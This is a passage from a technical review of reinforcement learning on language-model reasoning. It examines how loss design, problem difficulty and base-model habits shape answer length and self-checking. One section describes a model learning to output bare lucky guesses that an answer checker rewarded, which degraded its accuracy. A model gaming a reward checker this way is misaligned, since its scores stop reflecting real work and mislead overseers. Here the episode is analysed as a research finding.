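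Many recipes have no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, for example, left it out, and under their loss a group in which every attempt earns zero produces no update. At the same difficulty, problems that the model never solves can therefore lengthen answers under PPO with a fixed penalty for failure, shorten them under GRPO with a KL penalty, or have no direct effect under GRPO without one.

The effect of unsolvable problems is harder to isolate in a larger training set. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which the sampler dropped problems that the model solved every time. The remaining problems became steadily harder, and the average answer length rose sharply late in training. The paper attributes this rise to unsolvable problems, on which models often write until they approach the length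 limit. However, part of the rise may reflect the changing mix of problems in each batch.

### Corrections that make answers longer

Tang and colleagues compared a loss that divides by answer length with one that gives every token equal weight, and answers grew only under the second. Dividing by answer length therefore doesn't always make answers longer.

Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan found the same with a different algorithm, GSPO, in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits the size of updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text, with each algorithm, changing only the loss. Answers lengthened under GRPO and shortened under GSPO, even though both divide by answer length.

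The Meituan team attributes the difference to the balance between successes and failures. In GRPO the two contribute roughly equally to each update, so the preference for short successes and the preference for long failures largely offset each other. GSPO's limits exclude more of the failures, so the successes dominate, and dividing by length then favours short answers. When the team multiplied each answer's loss by its length to cancel the division, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's answers to test problems averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7%.

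If this explanation is right, the same correction can shorten answers in one run and lengthen them in another, depending on whether failures or successes dominate the updates. Problem difficulty may affect which dominates, but the rules for limiting updates also affect it. The explanation could also account for Tang and colleagues' result, although they did not test it.

The problem set also affected answer length when the loss stayed the same. When the Meituan team used GSPO to train the image-and-text model on ViRL39K, a collection of mostly scientific questions with charts and diagrams, answers shortened. When the team added 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO project, answers lengthened. The team attributes this to the more complex reasoning the added problems require. The sets also differ in subject and format, so difficulty may not be the only cause, but the loss cannot explain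 why answers shortened in one run and lengthened in the other.

### Growth and content that the penalties leave unexplained

The way training penalises failures can explain why wrong answers lengthen more than correct ones, and why length keeps rising after the reward has levelled off. It explains less about why answers lengthen while the reward is still rising, since in Liu and colleagues' main experiment they did so even under the corrected loss.

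The theorem about stopping does not depend on dividing by length, so it still applies to each attempt under the corrected loss. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, and each attempt that ends normally has one stop token. The updates that make stopping less likely therefore have the same total weight as those that make it more likely, though they act at different points in different answers. Something else must favour longer answers. Perhaps longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often than shorter ones, as the demand view holds.

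Fatemi and colleagues expect average answer length to fall eventually as more problems become solvable. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer while its accuracy improved. Fatemi and colleagues could reply that a few problems the model still fails to solve are enough to keep answers growing, but this is hard to test without separate figures for solved and unsolved problems.

The penalties also do not explain what the added text contains. A model that becomes less likely to stop could lengthen its answer by checking its result, trying another method or repeating its last paragraph. Hu and colleagues counted answers that contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however" while training their 7-billion-parameter model. Around step 680, the reward, the average length and the length of correct answers with these words all began to rise faster. The researchers compared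 answers from before and after that point and found more pronounced reflection in the later ones. A general push against stopping would not by itself produce this reflection or the higher reward.

Yu and colleagues' experiments with small transformers are a more controlled test. With the same problems and algorithm, the models kept checking their work through training only when few of the checks rejected correct work. Training penalised failure in both cases, so the penalties cannot explain the difference.

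## The view that the base model supplies the behaviours

RLVR can only reinforce text that the model writes. On this view, it therefore changes how often existing behaviours occur but creates no new ones, and the problem set only determines which behaviours become more or less frequent.

On this view, how often a behaviour occurs before training matters a great deal. If a model checks its result in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one check. If it checks in only 0.01% of attempts, about one group in 1,250 will. If the view is right, adding a behaviour to a model before reinforcement learning, or removing it, should change what the model learns from the same problems.

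### Two models learning the same number puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts per puzzle and a cap of 1,024 tokens. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

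GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted four behaviours in the answers: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers). Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B still showed limited backtracking, so size alone did not close the gap. During training, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from about step 30, as it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little of either throughout.

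Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer explicit checks. It tried one combination after another until it reached the target, instead of noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. A model may therefore still be searching even when it writes fewer explicit checks.

The two models also differ in their pretraining data and perhaps in their arithmetic ability, so this comparison alone cannot show that the starting behaviours caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours within a single model. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using specified behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text.

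| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B | Result after reinforcement learning on Countdown |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples showing all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Examples showing all four behaviours, all with wrong answers | Same as with the correct examples |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
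| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The placeholder examples show that Llama needed more than practice in writing longer answers. The examples with wrong answers show that it did not need correct solutions to imitate, although a failed search can still contain sound arithmetic. These results are strong evidence that a model's starting behaviours affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning, at least on this puzzle.

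When the researchers instead primed Qwen with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the behaviours, even though it was training on the same kind of puzzles that had made them more frequent before. However, empty reasoning also teaches a model to answer without reasoning, so the experiment removed more than verification and backtracking.

The puzzles also influenced which behaviours the model kept. After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. This makes sense for Countdown, where checking a guess takes one short calculation. But subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming examples had paired each of them only with backtracking, so the outcome also depended on what else the model had learned to do. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour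 other behaviours, but they trained only on Countdown.

Verification and backtracking were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical web collections. To make the text rich in these behaviours, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B select suitable documents and rewrite them as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reflective habits of the Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining data. If that is right, a base model may have learned its checking habits partly from text that other models wrote.

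### Behaviour counts in ten base models

Zeng and colleagues trained their ten base models on grade-school and competition mathematics. The changes in the behaviours that GPT-4o labelled varied widely:

| Base model | Training set | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% of answers |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from low levels |
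| Mistral-7B | Easy | All behaviours stayed rare |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Medium | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also rose |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Hard | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also rose |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B | Hard | Behaviours were common from the start and barely changed, although answers lengthened |

Because the team matched the problems to each model's ability, many comparisons in the table mix the effects of the model and the problems. The fairest comparison is between Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B, which had the same problems, prompt style and training settings. Reflection rose steeply in one and hardly at all in the other, so the problems alone cannot have determined the change. The models trained on the Easy set also diverged, although their prompts were not all the same.

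These results do not rule out the demand view. If solving the problems takes a certain amount of checking, training should increase checking in a model that does less than that, but need not increase it in a model that already does enough. The two views differ on how much models that start far apart will reflect by the end of training. If their rates of reflection end up similar, the problems are probably setting the level, but if the gap persists however long training goes on, the starting model matters more.

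A model that starts with a low rate of reflection can still learn to reflect more. Llama-3.1-8B did so without any priming, whereas the smaller Llama-3.2-3B hardly did on Countdown. The two runs differed in model size, problems and algorithm, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A model can also improve without reflecting more. Qwen-2.5-32B's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 61.9% while its behaviour counts barely changed.

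### Tuning on short solutions first

Before DeepSeek-R1, developers usually fine-tuned a model on written solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tested how this fine-tuning affects reflection. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, saved copies after 100 and 500 steps, and trained each copy with reinforcement learning.

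The fine-tuned copies started with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off lower, and their answers did not grow as long. In the copy fine-tuned for 100 steps, verification, backtracking and enumeration peaked at lower rates than in the model trained directly from the base. In the copy fine-tuned for 500 steps, verification and enumeration declined markedly late in reinforcement learning. Short solutions rarely show a writer switching approach, so imitating them plausibly makes checking and backtracking too rare for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

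Less variety in the model's attempts could also explain the result. If fine-tuning makes the attempts more alike, reinforcement learning has fewer distinct attempts to reinforce, whether or not the missing ones were reflective. An experiment with OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset not limited to short mathematical solutions, gives this explanation some support. Average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 49.6% without fine-tuning, 44.6% after 20 fine-tuning steps and 34.4% after 1,000.

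Gandhi and colleagues also fine-tuned on written solutions to prime their models, but this had the opposite effect, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than the fine-tuning itself. *SkillFactory* describes a way to add missing skills, such as verification and retrying, without a stronger model to imitate. It rearranges a model's own samples into training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning.

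### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues looked for reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model's answers to 500 MATH questions already contained a fair number of phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used such phrases more often on the same questions, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. The "aha moment" that DeepSeek-AI reported was therefore probably an increase in something the base model already did.

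*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looks for the behaviour earlier, in partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 models. The more pretraining a version had, the more often it explicitly pointed out its own errors on examples designed to mislead it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the pretraining of a base model, and criticises earlier claims that reinforcement learning produced such behaviour. It notes that Tang and colleagues reported the emergence of self-verification without saying how often the base model used reflective words. It also treats *DAPO*'s example of a model learning to write "wait a moment" as an isolated case.

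Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tested how easily a base model can be brought to reflect. They searched answers to the MATH-500 problems for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Only 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers contained one, compared with almost all answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They then gave the base model the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where it first reflected. When the base model continued from there, it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

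Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reflect is latent in the pretrained model. However, the inserted text is in the style of a model that constantly second-guesses itself, and base models are good at continuing a style. The 18.6% result shows that the base model can reflect in a suitable context, but not that it would create such a context itself during training.

Their second experiment used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Even in the base model, the activations just before a reflective word differed systematically from those at the same punctuation marks or words elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues computed the average difference and used it to strengthen that pattern as the model wrote. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers roughly doubled in length. This is better evidence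 of a usable ability in the base model, because the intervention adds no reflective text for the model to copy.

The 0.6% figure is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' description of larger Qwen2.5 models as reflective from the start. Part of the difference may come from model size, and part from the counting method, since Zhu and colleagues searched only for particular words.

### Changing a behaviour's starting probability

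Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied how often models wrote out one film quotation exactly, a behaviour that can be identified without interpretation. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it. They then trained all the copies with reinforcement learning, giving a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. They measured each rate over 10,000 samples.

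| Model | Unmodified copy, before → after | Copy with raised probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

All the copies trained to avoid the quotation started at 0.00% and stayed there. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with such rewards cannot teach a behaviour that the model has almost no chance of producing. They count Qwen3-1.7B among the failures, but its twentyfold increase looks more like slow learning. While a behaviour is rare, training reinforces it roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it improved rapidly, and Qwen3-1.7B initially produced the behaviour only a seventh as often, so a longer run might have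 succeeded.

The team repeated the experiment with a single AIME problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 3.9% to only 10.2%. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the correct derivation, reinforcement learning raised the share from 26.6% to 85.9%.

The researchers then gave partial credit. For the quotation, the reward depended on how closely the text matched; for the AIME problem, another model awarded points for five intermediate steps. The unmodified models now did much better, with 48.8% for Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation and 92.2% on the AIME problem. Clay and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can therefore teach new behaviours, and that the apparent limit comes from rewarding only complete success.

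Their results support a narrower claim, because both successes began with behaviours that already occurred, at rates of 0.48% and 3.9%. Where the measured starting rate was zero, partial credit did not produce the full behaviour either. The model trained to avoid the correct AIME answer came closest to being an exception. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for either completing all five steps or giving a particular near-miss answer. It may have learned most of the derivation while still avoiding the final number.

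Checking one's work is easier for training to find than reciting a quotation, because a check can take many forms and can occur on thousands of different problems. Training therefore has many more chances to reinforce one. The rates at which the quotation failed to spread are thus weak evidence of how common checking must be before it can spread.

Clay and colleagues also used random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. After training on 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate on mathematics tests. When trained on 10,000 varied user prompts instead, it improved little on one test and got worse on the other. A fine-tuned OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics problems dropped from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%. The researchers argue that narrow training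 strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, which helps only if that is usually correct. They suggest that common answers receive more random rewards because the model samples them more often. Under GRPO, though, common answers would also receive more random penalties, so frequency alone cannot explain the effect.

### Telling rare behaviours from absent ones

The rise in reflection in Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create this behaviour, which Zeng and colleagues describe as emerging "from scratch". They also found that the trained model could solve problems that the base model rarely or never solved. On two competition tests, its solve rate was 13 to 30 percentage points higher than the base model's when both had the same number of attempts, up to 128 per problem. They take this as strong evidence that training did more than raise the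 likelihood of correct answers the base model could already produce.

Neither result shows that the base model lacked the behaviour. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 12% chance of solving it in 128 attempts. The near-zero rate of reflection may also be partly due to how base models respond to prompts. Zeng and colleagues report that, early in training, base models often continue into irrelevant text instead of stopping, and an answer that has moved away from the problem is unlikely to contain a check.

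More generally, if a behaviour does not occur in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is about 0.6% for 500 answers and 0.03% for 10,000.

Training also samples far more answers than most tests of the base model. Zeng and colleagues generated 8,192 attempts per training step. Suppose a base model checks its work once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 500 answers would contain no examples of this 95% of the time, yet the behaviour would appear about 80 times in 100 training steps even if its rate never rose. If those attempts succeeded more often than the others, training could make the behaviour common, and it would seem new even though the base model already had it.

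A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so no behaviour is strictly absent from the base model. But training can reinforce a behaviour only if it is likely to occur often enough during the run. A large run could therefore reinforce a behaviour that is too rare to be reinforced in a small one.

A behaviour that never occurs in training could still become more likely. Each update changes parameters that affect many kinds of text, so reinforcing one behaviour can strengthen related ones. A model that learns to recalculate intermediate results might also start to check final answers. Whether that counts as a new behaviour depends on how broadly one defines the behaviour that was reinforced.

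Researchers could measure rare behaviours in the base model without sampling its outputs. At each point where a trained model begins to check its work, they could calculate the probability that the base model would begin a check there. If that probability were already substantial, training would mainly have had to bring the model to such points more often. The method would miss checks that the base model would have phrased differently or made elsewhere.

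A more direct test would be to suppress reflection in a base model until it was unlikely to occur even once in a full training run, and then train copies of that model on different problem sets, some where checking helps and some where it does not. If reflection returned only where checking helps, the problems would have done more than select among behaviours the model readily shows. If it returned nowhere, while a copy without the suppression became more reflective on the same problems, the starting model would be the limiting factor. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with empty reasoning comes closest to this test, but it used only one kind of puzzle and suppressed all reasoning rather than reflection alone.

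## What happens when only the difficulty of the training problems changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of difficulty by keeping the model and the algorithm fixed and changing only the problems. Three teams have done this in mathematics, and their results seem to conflict. Training on harder problems lengthened the answers of one base model but ruined the training of another. A distilled reasoning model, whose answers were already long, gave shorter answers when trained on each of three problem sets. The sets differed in difficulty, but the model could sometimes solve the problems in all of them.

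### Two base models on three training sets

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on each of their Easy, Medium and Hard sets of GSM8K and MATH problems. They used GRPO with a loss that gives every token equal weight.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, easier training problems led to lower accuracy and shorter answers. The effect was strongest on the Easy set, where answers became shorter during training. Mistral-7B's accuracy instead got worse as the problems got harder, and on the Hard set its answers grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Zeng and colleagues call this a training collapse and conclude that problems must match what the base model can already do.

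The models' accuracy before training shows how large the mismatch was. Mistral-7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K questions and 4.2% of the 500 MATH test problems. If it had the same chance on every problem, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer on GSM8K, but only 29% would on MATH. The share was probably lower on the Hard set, which leaves out the two easiest levels. The Easy set was too easy for Qwen-2.5-7B, which started at 88.2% on GSM8K. At least a third of its groups would contain eight correct answers and give training nothing to learn from.

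The growth in the length of Mistral-7B's answers on the Hard set is therefore poor evidence that hard problems produce careful reasoning, especially since its answers were often incoherent even after training on the Easy set. The researchers saw the same symptom when they trained the much stronger Mistral-Small-24B on the Hard set and varied only the number of attempts per problem. With one or four attempts, answers grew rapidly and accuracy did not improve. With 32 attempts, accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher than with eight. Answers can apparently grow because the rewards give a model too little information, and one possible cause is training on problems that are too hard for the model.

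The Qwen-2.5-7B result fits the demand view better, since accuracy and length both rose with difficulty. But the Easy set differs from the others in type as well as difficulty. Many of its problems are everyday word problems with short solutions, and a model that practises on them may simply learn to write short ones. The Medium and Hard sets are easier to compare because both come entirely from MATH, and the Hard set still gave longer answers and higher accuracy.

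The researchers did not compare verification or backtracking across the three sets, so the longer answers may not have contained more of either. In their main run on the Hard set, Qwen-2.5-7B's answers lengthened while its behaviour counts barely changed.

### Three sets of four AIME problems

Fatemi and colleagues trained a distilled reasoning model on three sets, each containing four problems from AIME 2024, using both PPO and GRPO on each set. They estimated each problem's pass rate from 64 attempts, and the sets averaged 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. In all six runs, answers became shorter as accuracy rose.

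This counts against a simple version of the demand view, in which harder problems always lead to longer answers. But the range of difficulty was narrow. The middle set combined two problems from the easiest set with two from the hardest. Even at a pass rate of 0.16, about 75% of groups of eight would contain at least one success, so the experiment does not cover problems the model rarely solves. When the same team used PPO on problems a distilled model never solved, answers lengthened. The direction must therefore change somewhere between a pass rate of zero and the range tested.

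A model that trains repeatedly on four problems could also memorise their answers and stop working them out. Another of the team's experiments makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on eight MATH problems and tested it on other questions:

| Test | Mean length before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 tokens | 84.2% → 81.0% |
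| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 tokens | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Science and engineering questions from MMLU | 2,597 → 821 tokens | 40.6% → 53.1% |

The model also gave shorter answers on new problems, with little loss of accuracy. However, the team chose this saved version of the model for its short answers and reasonable accuracy, so the figures may differ from those at which training would have levelled off.

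All eight training problems came from MATH level 5, which is also part of Zeng and colleagues' Hard set. Training on similar problems lengthened the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B but shortened those of the distilled model, so the difficulty level assigned by humans cannot explain both results.

### Subsets that the model solves always, sometimes or never

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (hereafter *Mechanistically Interpreting*) sorts MATH problems by the results of eight attempts, so difficulty refers to the model and not to people. The researchers trained three models with GRPO on different subsets, using the same number of attempts for each subset and a cap of 3,072 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

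| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy: all eight attempts correct | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium: at least one correct | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard: none correct | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

The paper concludes that medium problems help most. One of its definitions of medium excludes easy problems, but the formula it gives for this comparison counts every problem with at least one success as medium, which would include them. The results are therefore better evidence for leaving out hard problems than for leaving out easy ones.

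The advantage of the medium subset over the full set is also small, at 0.45 points for the smaller Qwen model and 0.95 for the larger. For comparison, solving one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. Training only on hard problems makes a much larger difference, lowering scores by 5.75 and 11.24 points compared with the full set. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, no subset produced a clear improvement over the untrained model, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from one model family.

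The researchers also varied how many failures it took for a problem to count as hard. As they raised the number from one to eight, average accuracy after training fell steadily in both Qwen models, from 34.0% to 31.9% in the smaller and from 42.0% to 35.5% in the larger. They call the effect of hard problems irregular, which is true of individual benchmarks but not of these averages.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the mathematics the same but made the hard problems easier to solve. They gave the model the original answer and asked it to find one of the quantities in the question instead. After training on these rewritten problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 36.9%, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. (The paper's comparison makes the gain look larger because its row for the original hard problems repeats the scores listed elsewhere for the untrained model.) The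 result suggests that the hard subset was useless because the model rarely solved its problems. But a problem with several quantities can be rewritten as several new questions, so greater variety may also have helped.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see how much individual problems matter, the researchers picked ten from each difficulty group and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each one separately. The ten runs on easy problems raised average benchmark accuracy from 31.1% to about 35.1%, with little variation. Training on the whole easy subset raised it less.

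A single easy problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so training probably brought out something the model could already do, such as finishing an answer in the required form. Fatemi and colleagues' results support this. In their tests, training on four problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 33.5% to 63.1%, but in *Mechanistically Interpreting* the same model scored about 65% without any training. Most of the apparent learning in one study may therefore come from differences in prompting and testing.

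The single-problem runs are also a weak comparison of easy and medium problems, because the difficulty labels largely reflected luck. The model had solved each of the ten easy problems in all eight earlier attempts, but their average rewards when training began were between 0.70 and 0.88. At least six of the ten medium problems started in the same range.

The hard problems gave much more varied results. Some improved the model, while others pushed its accuracy far below the starting level. One harmful problem was a geometry question that requires several steps with angles. In some attempts, the model wrote only the boxed answer, 40, which happened to be correct. The checker rewarded these guesses, and training reinforced them.

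Over 58 steps, the model's average answer on test problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. The researchers suggest watching answer length for early signs of such failures.

A lucky guess on a hard problem is especially influential under GRPO, because a lone success gets a large advantage and the loss in this experiment divides by answer length. If a 50-token guess is the only success in a group of eight, each of its tokens has a weight of 0.053. This is about 70 times the absolute weight of each token in a 500-token failure.

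Some problems have low pass rates because the recorded answer is wrong. In one example from the paper, a man takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the task is to find the total cost. The correct total is $574, but the recorded answer is 41, the cost for one day. To earn a reward, the model must leave out the multiplication by 14. Such errors will be overrepresented among problems that a model rarely solves, so experiments on hard problems partly measure the effect of wrong recorded answers.

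### What changed inside the model

The researchers also compared the models' internal activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a set of 24,576. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from a model trained on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on the easy, medium or hard subset.

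To find features related to reasoning, the team gave each feature i the score

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here μ⁺ is the feature's average activation on a fixed list of words associated with reasoning, and μ⁻ is its average activation on all other tokens. H ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the different groups of listed words. α controls how much that evenness counts.

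The team then looked for features whose score rose strongly under one kind of training but not under the other two. There were five such features for easy problems, four for medium and 35 for hard. A closer look at example solutions showed what each kind of training strengthened:

| Training problems | Features that became stronger |
|---|---|
| Easy | Direct calculation and brief answers |
| Medium | Words that introduce conclusions, check proofs or describe the solver's own steps |
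| Hard | Connecting words, filler forms of "to be", letters for points in geometry, and symbols for subscripts |

According to the abstract, hard problems activate "reasoning-related features", but in the detailed results, training on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened surface patterns, including what the paper calls "discourse glue". It suppressed more reasoning features than either of the other two kinds of training, although it also strengthened many.

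Both descriptions can be accurate because the score depends on a list of words. A feature that responds to connecting words can score highly even if the surrounding text contains no useful reasoning, a weakness the score shares with keyword counts. In the model trained on all the problems, the researchers counted a feature that responds to "The final answer is" as a new reasoning behaviour, though it may reflect only a formatting habit. The 35 features therefore show that training on hard problems changed the model in distinctive ways, but not that it taught the model to reason more carefully.

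The evidence for stronger reasoning is best for medium problems, because training on them reinforced features that include words for verification and the model also became more accurate. The features that easy problems reinforced match the model's outputs, which became shorter and more direct.

### Why the same difficulty can lengthen or shorten answers

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how long the models' answers were before training. Zeng and colleagues' base models began with short answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B, for example, went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 on the Easy set. The distilled models began with answers thousands of tokens long, so they had much more to cut.

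Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model, fits the same pattern. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained it on 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO project, using plain GRPO with no reward for brevity. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, its answers shrank from 9,250 to 5,998 tokens on average, and its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.6%. The Meituan team added the same collection to the training set of an image-and-text model that wrote much shorter answers, and that model's answers lengthened, although the team used a different algorithm.

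But starting length cannot explain every change in answer length. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers started at the same length in all three of Zeng and colleagues' runs, yet they became shorter on the Easy set and longer on the Hard set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers were already short before the lucky guesses made them even shorter.

Wang and colleagues offer a more general measure, the correlation between length and correctness among attempts at the same problem. They say the model is overthinking when the correlation is negative, meaning shorter attempts are more often correct, and underthinking when it is positive. They use this measure to decide when answers can safely be shortened, but it also suggests whether ordinary training is likely to lengthen or shorten them.

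A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that one update multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + ηA, where A is its GRPO advantage and η is a small positive number. For a problem with pass rate p, the average length then changes by

$$\Delta L = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(L_{\text{correct}} - L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the two lengths are the averages for correct and wrong attempts at that problem. Answers lengthen if correct attempts are longer than wrong ones, and shorten if they are shorter. The pass rate affects only the size of the change. For pass rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16, the square root is 0.48, 0.43 and 0.37, so Fatemi and colleagues' three sets should push length with fairly similar force, in a direction that depends on the gap.

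This calculation is simplified. It leaves out, for example, that real updates change token probabilities, that their effects spread to other problems, and that a loss that divides by answer length changes the balance between short and long attempts. It still shows how difficulty could have opposite effects in different models, because harder problems may change which attempts succeed, and the result depends on what the model already writes.

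The distilled models probably had a negative correlation between answer length and correctness, since their correct answers were much shorter on average than their wrong ones. However, these averages can be misleading because they combine different problems. For example, a model might solve an easy problem 90% of the time, using 400 tokens when it is right and 300 when it is wrong, and a hard problem 10% of the time, using 1,000 tokens when right and 900 when wrong. The correct answers are longer on each problem, but over both problems they average 460 tokens and the wrong ones 840. Only a comparison within each problem can show whether training should favour longer or shorter answers.

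For Qwen-2.5-7B, the explanation holds only if longer attempts succeed more often than shorter ones on the Hard set and less often on the Easy set. This is plausible, because a long answer to a grade-school question often contains a mistake and a short answer to a competition problem may have skipped a necessary step. But Zeng and colleagues' curves combine correct and wrong answers, so they don't show whether this is true.

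The token cap can also make the correlation negative, because an answer that reaches the cap is long and almost always gets no reward. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B rose steadily as they allowed longer answers, so some of the answers that a lower cap cuts off would have been correct with more space. This effect is strongest for models that already write close to the cap, and much weaker for a base model that writes a few hundred tokens with a cap of 8,192.

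A low length limit can also keep answers from getting longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became much more accurate on the Hard set without writing longer answers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its small context window left little room, and that the problems may have been too easy for a model specialised in mathematics, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also show that the correlation changes during training. When they rewarded shorter answers directly, it began negative and moved towards zero, while accuracy fell. One such reward cut Qwen3-8B's answers to 3,967 tokens but reduced accuracy to 64.4%. When they instead gave extra weight to the shortest correct attempt in each group, answers averaged 5,133 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.7%. Some of the text in the model's long answers was therefore unnecessary, but cutting too much reduced accuracy.

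A negative correlation between answer length and reward does not always mean that a model is overthinking. In the geometry example, the rewarded attempts were short because they were guesses, and shortening the other answers removed reasoning that the model needed. The correlation may still have correctly predicted that answers would get shorter.

The correlation is also undefined when every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails. Any change in length must then come from other problems or from other parts of the algorithm, such as PPO's fixed penalty for failure. This limits what the correlation can explain about Mistral-7B on the Hard set, where most groups of attempts probably contained no correct answer.

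## What logic puzzles, mathematics and software tasks each teach

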